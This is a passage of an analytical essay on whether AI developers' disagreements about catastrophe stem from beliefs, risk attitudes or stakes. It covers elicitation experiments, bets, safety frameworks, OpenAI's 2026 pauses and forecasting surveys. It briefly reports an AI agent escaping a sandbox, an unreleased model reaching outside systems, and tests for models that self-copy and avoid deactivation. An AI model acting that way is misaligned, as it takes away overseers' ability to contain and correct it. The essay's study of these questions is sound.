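3. stated the sure sum that was as good as a bet on a second urn, which was known to hold as many white balls as the participant had guessed.

Suppose someone guesses 48 white balls and prices the bet on the known urn at 46% of the prize and the bet on the unknown urn at 40%. A person with no reason to favor either color, and no aversion to risk or ambiguity, would pay 50%. Belief therefore lowers the price by 2 percentage points, risk attitude by another 2, and ambiguity attitude by the remaining 6.

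On average, participants priced the unknown bet 13.4% below the neutral price. Ambiguity attitude accounted for nearly 80% of this discount, risk attitude for about 15% and belief for about 5%. Only the effect of ambiguity attitude was statistically significant.

Participants then watched 15 draws from the unknown urn, with the ball returned each time. The effect of ambiguity fell to about zero, and participants now priced the bet 15.2% above the neutral price, which Li and Wilde based on the share of white balls drawn. Beliefs accounted for 8.3 percentage points of that, although the evidence for this was weak. Participants updated too slowly, moving on average only about 36% of the way from their previous guess towards the share of white balls drawn so far. The urn held 40 white balls, so people who started near 50 and moved slowly would have remained too optimistic.

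The 80% figure explains why the average price was low, not why participants differed from each other, so it doesn't show that ambiguity attitude accounts for 80% of the disagreement between AI developers. If half the participants had guessed 30 white balls and the other half 70, the average effect of belief would have been zero, even though their beliefs differed sharply. Li and Wilde found wide variation in all three effects. Their participants also began with no evidence to disagree about, whereas AI developers have years of test results and interpret them differently.

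Another weakness of the method is that rewarding people for naming the exact number encourages them to report the number they think most likely, which may not be the average they expect. Someone who thought 60 white balls was the most likely number, but thought there might be none, would price the unknown bet below the known one even if ambiguity didn't bother them. Li and Wilde's calculation would count that difference as ambiguity aversion. They also estimated each person's full range of beliefs with a statistical model and got similar results.

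### Perceived risk in four countries

In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Risk Perception, but Cross-Cultural Similarities in Attitudes Towards Perceived Risk* (1998), the psychologists Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee tested whether groups of people differ in how much risk they see or in their attitude toward it. People in China, the United States, Germany and Poland said how much they would pay for a set of risky investments and how risky each one seemed. The Chinese would pay the most and the Americans the least, so by a standard analysis the Chinese would count as less risk-averse. But the Chinese also judged the investments least risky, and the Americans judged them most risky. After accounting for these judgments, Weber and Hsee found little difference in attitude. People in all four countries tended to pay less for investments that seemed riskier to them.

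This result does not show that AI developers differ mainly in belief, because a rating of how risky something seems is not a probability. Two people can accept the same odds and rate a gamble differently because one of them would suffer more from losing. Weber and Hsee suggested a difference of this kind in their "cushion hypothesis", which says that Chinese investors could rely more on family and friends for help after a loss and so, in the terms used here, had different stakes.

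A 1999 follow-up by Hsee and Weber fits this explanation. Chinese students took more risks than American students with investments, but not in medical or academic decisions, where money from relatives would help less. So the original difference does not seem to reflect a general attitude to risk.

Researchers could adapt the design by describing the same imaginary model, with the same test results, to senior staff at several AI companies. They would ask each person for the probability of a catastrophe, the size of the loss, and the smallest gain that would justify deployment. The answers would all concern the same model, unlike the decisions about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But the answers would be the views of individuals, and a company's decision also depends on its board and investors.

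### Getting round the stakes

A person's stake in an event can also distort their bets on it. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) uses theory and an experiment to study how a financial stake in an event may bias the beliefs people report about it. Someone who works at an AI company and owns shares in it has such a stake. Pride can have a similar effect. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, people liked to bet that they would do well and disliked betting that they would do badly. A developer who bets on the safety of its own model might therefore seem more confident than it is.

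Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, suggests asking about a related event instead. In the paper's example, a man is paralyzed and his wife values money more if he recovers, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is. He joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise receives a placebo. Nobody tells her which one he gets. She then estimates how likely it is that he received the drug, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he stays paralyzed.

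Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her stakes no longer distort her bets. Her answers must also average 50%, the known chance that he received the drug. If x is her probability that he recovers,

0.8x + 0.4 × (1 − x) = 0.5,

so x is 25%. She therefore thinks there is a 25% × 20%, or 5%, chance that he takes the placebo and recovers. The chance that he takes the placebo is 50%, so she must think he has a 10% chance of recovery without the drug. This is the belief she had before anyone mentioned the trial.

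The treatment is the *proxy*, which must meet four conditions set by Tsakas. The person must not care about the proxy once she knows the main outcome. Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. She must accept the stated probability of the proxy. She must also believe the proxy is related to the main event, because otherwise her two answers would be the same and x could take any value. An experimenter can check the last condition from her answers, but has to argue for the other three.

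A proxy could in principle separate C from D, which none of the earlier tests could do in practice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a developer's model runs with an extra monitoring system, and nobody tells the developer the result. Both C and D think the system would cut the chance of catastrophe by three quarters, from 4% to 1% for C and from 1% to 0.25% for D. If a catastrophe happens, both would put the chance that the system was running at 20%. If none happens, C would put it at 50.8% and D at 50.2%.

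Changing one answer by about half a percentage point is therefore enough to change the implied belief from 4% to 1%. Someone who rounded that answer to 50% would seem certain that no catastrophe could happen. Few people can state their beliefs so precisely, especially about imaginary conditions.

Proxies are more promising for the moderate probabilities behind an estimate of catastrophe. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) discusses how to learn how many patients a drug company's chief executive expects a drug to cure, using as a proxy a patient characteristic whose distribution is known. For AI, the question might be what share of clinics a model could break into, and the proxy might be old software. If half of all clinics are known to run it, an experimenter could ask a developer what share of the vulnerable clinics run it, and what share of the secure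 ones. Answers of 80% and 40% would imply that the developer thinks a quarter of clinics are vulnerable. Someone could check that belief by testing a sample of clinics with their permission.

### Bets on the end of the world

Matching probabilities fail completely when the event is human extinction. A prize that someone would receive after extinction is worthless, so everyone matches it with a known chance of 0%. Suppose the prize is instead payable in 2030 if humanity survives. The person compares it with a known chance of a prize in 2030, which is also worth something only if humanity survives. The risk of extinction reduces the value of both bets in the same proportion, so everyone matches the survival bet with a known chance of 100%. The two answers add up to 100%, and an experimenter who took them literally would conclude that nobody thinks extinction is possible.

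A proxy works slightly better. An experimenter could reward an answer about what happened if humanity survived, but nobody could reward one about what happened if it died out. In the monitoring example, the answer about survival differs between C and D, though only by that half a percentage point.

The alternative is to give the money in advance to the person who expects extinction, as in the loan from A to C. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

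If both men ignored interest and Caplan was sure of repayment, the bet would be fair at a 50% chance of extinction. But 13 years is a long time to wait. Write p for the probability of extinction by 2030, r for the yearly rate at which Caplan discounts later spending for reasons other than extinction, and t for the chance that Yudkowsky pays if the world survives. Caplan gains from the bet if

2 × t × (1 − p) > (1 + r)¹³.

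The table gives the probability of extinction at which he would break even.

| Yearly discount rate | Certain of repayment | 90% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| 2% | 35.3% | 28.1% | 19.1% |
| 4% | 16.7% | 7.5% | never worthwhile |

If Caplan discounted at 2% and trusted Yudkowsky completely, accepting the bet would imply only that he put the chance of extinction below about 35%. If Yudkowsky had the same discount rate and intended to pay, his acceptance would imply that he put the chance above about 35%. With a discount rate of 5.5% or more, Yudkowsky would gain from the bet even if he thought extinction was impossible, because he would be taking out a cheap loan.

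These calculations assume that the alternative to the bet is to spend the money now. If Caplan would otherwise have invested his $100, the probability of extinction cancels out, because his investment would also be worthless if the world ended. He should then compare the bet's return, about 5.5% a year above inflation, with what he could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Likewise, a bank loan at less than 5.5% above inflation would be better for Yudkowsky than the bet, however likely he thought extinction was, because he would have to repay either one only if the world survived.

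People can also bet for reasons other than profit. Caplan was known for winning his public bets, and Yudkowsky joked about using that record to save the world. $100 is little enough that the joke or the publicity could matter more than the money.

A larger bet would make these motives less important, but it still couldn't tell our developers apart. Over 13 years, the difference between a 1% and a 4% chance of extinction affects a lender as much as a difference of about 0.24 percentage points in the yearly discount rate, or the difference between certainty and 97% confidence that the borrower will repay. An observer could infer which probability a developer believed from the terms of the bet only by knowing the developer's discount rate and its trust in the other side that precisely.

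## What AI developers have said and done

Bets reveal little about what developers believe, but the heads of several AI companies have also discussed the probability of disaster in interviews, where no money depended on their answers. Their companies have published rules for handling dangerous models, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work.

### Probabilities stated in public

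Five well-known statements come from the heads of four companies.

| Speaker and date | Probability | Event described |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI (now SpaceXAI), March 2024 | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity |
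| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, July 2025 | No figure, but above zero and probably not negligible | "Doom", without a definition |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2023 | No figure | "Lights out for all of us", as the bad case |

Only Amodei's two figures are roughly comparable, though the second is for a vaguer event. In 2023 Amodei counted misuse of AI and conflict between nations as well as failures of the models. Musk's event, extinction, is only one kind of civilizational catastrophe, so anyone who puts extinction at 20% must put Amodei's 2023 event at 20% or more. Musk could therefore be more worried than Amodei, even though his range is lower. None of these statements gave a time frame, and a 20% chance within ten years is much more alarming than the same chance within two centuries.

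The figures also cover everything that anyone might do with AI, whereas our developers' 1% and 4% are for a single deployment. This makes a large difference. Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that someone else's model will cause a catastrophe, and that releasing its own model would raise the total to 25.1%. Holding back is worth −125, because A would suffer from the catastrophe too. Deploying is worth

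0.749 × 10 − 0.251 × 500 = −118.01,

so A deploys. It would do so as long as its own model added less than about 1.5 percentage points. The head of a company can therefore warn of a one in four chance of disaster and release a new model in the same month without contradiction.

B's rule doesn't favor either option here. The worst 25% of cases are all catastrophes whether or not B deploys, so B values both options at −500. If other companies' models carried a 10% chance of catastrophe instead, B would accept up to 0.29 percentage points of extra risk and A up to 1.76. Their attitudes to risk would still matter, but nobody could infer them from the 10% figure.

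*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a further reason not to treat these numbers as simple forecasts. Amodei rejects the view of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if companies are careless and 10% if they are careful, and thinks the two are equally likely. That person's overall figure is 25%. Someone who agreed about both risks but thought companies were more likely to be careful would give a lower overall figure. The two would disagree about how companies will behave, and more tests of the models would do little to settle that.

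Musk also said in 2024 that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one, a judgment that involves values as well as beliefs. If building AI created a 20% risk of extinction that wouldn't otherwise exist, a risk-neutral person should build it only if the benefit of success would be at least a quarter as large as the harm of extinction. But someone who expects other people to build it anyway would need much less reason to do so.

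### Four points in the safety frameworks

Each of the five leading American developers has published a *safety framework*, a document that says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies revise these often. This comparison uses OpenAI's and Meta's versions from early 2025, Google DeepMind's and xAI's from later that year, and Anthropic's from February 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

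None of these versions gives a probability of catastrophe that the company would tolerate. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "acceptable level". xAI did commit to numbers, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden requests, but these are targets for test scores. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet European rules. It covers events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. That threshold specifies how severe an event must be but not how likely it may be, which is the opposite problem from limits that cap only probability.

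Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the risk estimates developers publish mostly measure what models can do. They point out that a capability is a source of risk, and that measuring it leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom and with what result. They treat how much risk society should tolerate as a separate, subjective question and leave it to policymakers.

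A numerical limit would reflect a developer's risk attitude and stakes. In our example, A and C would both set the limit at 1.96%, since they have the same stakes and are risk-neutral. B would set it at 0.49%, because it multiplies the probability by four, and D would set it at 0.48%, because it treats the loss as 4.125 times as large. B and C refuse the same deployment, but their published limits would differ by a factor of four. We still couldn't tell B from D by their limits. If the developers used a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" instead of a number, all four could publish the same framework.

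The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI's uses a fixed baseline, covering dangers that are new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. Under Meta's, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model may no longer count once a rival has released something equally dangerous. The choice of baseline is mainly about stakes, because it determines which harm the company holds itself responsible for, but it also requires a belief about what rivals' models can do. The weakness of a moving baseline is that if five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and each compares itself only with what is already available, all five can pass while the total rises by five points.

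OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each left open the possibility of loosening safeguards if a rival moves first. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind makes some of its measures depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to hold back any model for which it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It promised instead to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

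These clauses are strategic responses, based on the belief that restraint by one company does little good when others continue. In the race models, that belief holds only under some conditions. A company could make the change Anthropic made in February 2026 only because it had lost hope that others would follow, without changing its estimate of the danger or its willingness to accept it. An observer might still think the company had become less cautious.

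Finally, all five companies leave these decisions to people inside the company. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy decide together. Such rules determine whose beliefs and attitudes count, though they don't express a belief or an attitude themselves.

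### OpenAI's pauses

The most detailed record of a developer slowing down comes from OpenAI in the second half of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that in early August the company said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and that it paused some work and slowed the model down. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the early evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. eWeek reported that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

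Two weeks later, OpenAI had further and more worrying evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company now believed that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI still released Astra in September, with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI slowed down when it was unsure whether Astra was dangerous and went ahead when it was sure that it was. Its decision could depend on more than the model's capabilities, because under its framework a Critical rating calls for better safeguards but doesn't forbid a release. OpenAI could have thought that the safeguards more than made up for the extra capability, but its commercial interest in a release would explain the same decision.

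Slowing down because you can't rule something out sounds like aversion to ambiguity. A risk-neutral developer might do it too, if waiting would bring information. Suppose A's 1% comes from a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, in which case deploying it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A test will show which kind of model it is. If A deploys at once, its value is +4.9 as before. If it waits and the test finds a dangerous model, deployment would be worth

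0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −41,

so A would hold back and get nothing. In the other 90% of cases it would deploy safely and get 10. Waiting is therefore worth 9 before the cost of the delay, and A would give up as much as 4.1 units, nearly half of what it stands to gain, to see the result first. An observer who saw A wait might take it for B.

The second pause came after an AI agent escaped from a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

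A developer could choose an eleven-day pause without being averse to risk. If our 10 units were a year's gain and the pause lost a proportionate share of them, the loss would be about 0.3 units. A would accept that to cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.94%. Even if the real loss were ten times larger, because rivals used the time to catch up, a cut of about 0.6 points would be enough. Just after a model has broken out of its container, a risk-neutral developer could easily expect that much from better containment.

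OpenAI's actions after the pause are more informative than the pause's length. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a *safety case*, an organized argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

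A rule of this kind shifts the burden of proof, because work stops unless someone can argue that it is safe. Deciding how good the argument must be involves values, because it is Rudner's problem of how much evidence is enough. But the containment measures follow from the belief that the old sandbox didn't work, which any developer could form after an escape.

### The calls to slow down

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against "doomerism" and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The first reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

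OpenAI also changed its position and gave a similar explanation. On September 9, its head of global affairs endorsed four Californian bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane explained that the company had previously declined to support some of them but had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. Both companies therefore attributed their change of position to new facts. If we take them at their word, they changed their beliefs rather than their values. A company's beliefs are also more likely to change over one summer than its values are.

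But what changes a company's mind may not be what makes it differ from another company. Like B and C, two companies could change course in the same month and still differ as much as before.

Responses to Amodei's call were mostly favorable. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported it, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

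Developers who support the same policy can still differ widely, as developers E and F did when they wanted the same deployment for incompatible reasons. In Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backs safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but warns against concentrating AI in a few hands and adds that pacing doesn't mean stopping. For someone who fears both concentrated power and runaway AI, a slowdown that reduces one risk might increase the other. People who agree completely on how likely an AI is to escape human control could therefore still differ in what they see as at stake, or in what they believe a slowdown would do.

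Amodei's stakes are also more complicated than those in our example, where holding back is worth zero. The September essay describes a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It counts the loss of such cures as a harm of not building AI, along with the danger that authoritarian governments would build it instead. If holding back were worth −5 to A instead of zero, A would deploy at any chance of catastrophe up to about 2.9%, compared with 1.96% before. A developer who hopes for more from AI will accept more danger than another with the same beliefs about catastrophe and the same attitude to risk.

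In July, before the chief executives spoke, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that Constantin lists among the earlier calls behind OpenAI's later proposal. That many signatures show that concern isn't confined to a few executives, but they don't show how probable the signers think a disaster is. Some may have signed because they think one is likely, and others because they think even a small chance is intolerable. The number also doesn't show what the people who didn't sign believe, since some may have feared for their jobs.

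### Limits on capability, and how to measure it

In November OpenAI turned from pauses to a general rule in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman wrote with the company. The document proposes that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, than give up humanity's control over its future.

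This statement only ranks two certain outcomes, so it doesn't show extreme caution, even if it sounds that way. A, B, C and D all prefer 0 to −500, and A still deploys. To show their attitude to risk, Altman and Brockman would have to say what chance of losing control they would accept in return for the benefits. Lehane likewise promised that OpenAI will slow or stop when the safety risk is "unacceptable" without saying how high a risk that is.

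Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, a penalty, or who would check that companies comply. It leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which is a question about values that no experiment could answer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The model's *loss* is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, with the sign reversed. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a better predictor scores lower on both. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until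 they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that the companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,350, their losses per token are 0.75 and about 0.67. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second model, even though the two are equally good. Companies could avoid the problem by using the same passages and dividing total loss by the number of characters instead.

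Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in setting a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. It is also easy to game. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover.

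Pachocki and Kaplan both want to keep AI from developing faster than people can oversee it. They disagree about whether a model's loss tracks the danger, so their dispute is mostly about beliefs, and research could narrow it. For example, researchers could take models trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning and test how well loss predicts the skills that worry both companies.

In a technical dispute, each company still has a commercial reason to prefer some measures to others, even if every argument it makes is correct. A limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic before an equally capable rival, and a limit that ignored reinforcement learning would favor whichever company was best at it. Once everyone had accepted a measure, choosing where to set the limit would bring back the disagreement about values.

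Better access to evidence doesn't always bring agreement. The research organization METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. There was ambiguity even among people looking at the same material. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check whether a belief based on it is mistaken.

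OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as organizations that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. If the same people examine both companies, they may be able to say whether the companies' estimates differ, even if they can't publish the evidence.

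### Whether conduct reveals a risk attitude

OpenAI's actions could be used to argue that it is averse to risk. It slowed Astra before it knew that the model was dangerous. It stopped its largest training run and later halted its most capable models, and it called the resulting losses real. It then proposed that training should continue only when someone has documented that it is safe, and that the whole industry should accept limits based on the same principle. A readiness to give up likely gains to avoid an unlikely disaster would explain all of these decisions, whereas a risk-neutral company would have needed a separate reason each time to think that the danger justified the loss.

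This argument is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had a separate reason each time. It first slowed down after early test results, then paused in August after a break-in and in September after an escape. A company that cared only about expected value would also have reacted to these events. The case for aversion would be much stronger if OpenAI had paused when nothing had gone wrong and no test was pending.

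Commercial motives are a further difficulty. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September, while Altman was discussing a coordinated pause with staff, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that can't serve its existing customers gives up less by developing its next model slowly. Companies can also advertise a product's power by warning about danger, and a company that has already promised to be careful gains from a law that requires its rivals to be careful too.

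These motives don't prove that the companies are insincere. OpenAI argues that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind. A company would publish the same proposal whether it feared that a rival's model could cause a catastrophe or only wanted to slow its competitors down. Its support for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, such as a limit it would reach first, would be more informative evidence.

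What developers do also depends on what they expect their rivals to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expected these figures to change if companies coordinated on slowing down. They therefore reflect what Anthropic does when it can't rely on others to hold back, not what it would choose if it could. A coordinated slowdown wouldn't reveal an aversion to risk either, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down together even though they care only about profit.

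OpenAI and Anthropic are made up of thousands of people, whose views may differ. In November, Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later they published their joint proposal. Its wording shows what both were willing to sign, which may be narrower than what either believes.

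A company's decision rule can produce an attitude that nobody in the company has. Suppose three executives are risk-neutral and accept our stakes, but two put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the third at 4%. If any of them can veto a decision, the company accepts only what is worth zero or more at both probabilities, just as a coherent risk measure with those two scenarios would. The third executive vetoes deployment, valuing it at −10.4, and the other two veto the reverse of deployment, valuing it at −4.9. Refusing both sides of the same bet distinguished B from C, so an observer would conclude that the company was averse to risk or ambiguity. If the executives switched to majority voting, the company would deploy and look exactly like A, even though their beliefs and values had not changed.

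## Forecasts, surveys and recorded arguments about AI catastrophe

Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for their own estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, and some have tried to find out why the estimates differ. Each estimate is one person's opinion, whereas a company's decisions can reflect nobody's opinion. Forecasters also aren't deciding whether to release a model, so they don't need their estimates to justify that decision.

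### A tournament that changed few minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated risks to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

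Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss them, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already thought, on questions too distant for their answers to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were, which is much easier to establish than an error in a forecast about 2100.

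By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed faster than both groups expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
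| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI. The result is much weaker evidence about whether fast progress would end in extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

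These results therefore undermine one possible reason for the 0.38% estimate, without showing that it was a mistaken belief. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected AI to win Olympiad gold only around 2035 has lost that reason, and should either raise the estimate or explain why the date didn't matter.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the project as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

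The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mainly people who worked on AI safety, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They defined an *existential catastrophe* as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

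The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. After eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring, rather than because of the skeptics' arguments.

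Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because their probabilities differed, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how far AI experts usually disagree. It also isn't evidence that beliefs divide people more than values do, because the researchers did not look for pairs like A and B, who agree on the probability but disagree about what to do. The project is more useful for explaining why a gap in beliefs can persist after so much discussion.

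Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the two sides still disagreed. In a survey after the project, each side described its opponents' best arguments largely as the opponents had written them. By Aumann's theorem, people who had discussed their estimates for weeks and still disagreed must have started from different priors, distrusted each other's reasoning or reasoned badly.

There is good evidence of distrust. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how participants' estimates would change if they learned the answers to various questions by 2030. The most informative question for each group, apart from one about economic growth that ran until 2070, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named researchers in *alignment* (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend)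 halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates.

Participants also disagreed about what new evidence would mean. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants would see such growth as a sign of greater danger, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would see it as a sign of less danger, because people would have to control AI well to profit from it so much, and four would not change their estimates. Both groups were divided on this question. In the earlier example, A's and C's estimates moved together because they agreed about how strongly each result counted. People who disagree about whether a result suggests more or less danger can end up further apart after seeing it.

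### The best question closes a twentieth of the gap

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would do most to change people's minds. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR is the research organization that later assessed Anthropic.

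Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a skeptic and a concerned participant under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance that METR would find these abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. If we weight the two outcomes by how likely the pair think they are, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their risk estimates by only about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. All of that narrowing comes from the outcome in which METR doesn't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If METR did find them, the gap would grow.

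The skeptics' estimates were so low that no crux was likely to raise them much. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already brings the average to 0.1%.

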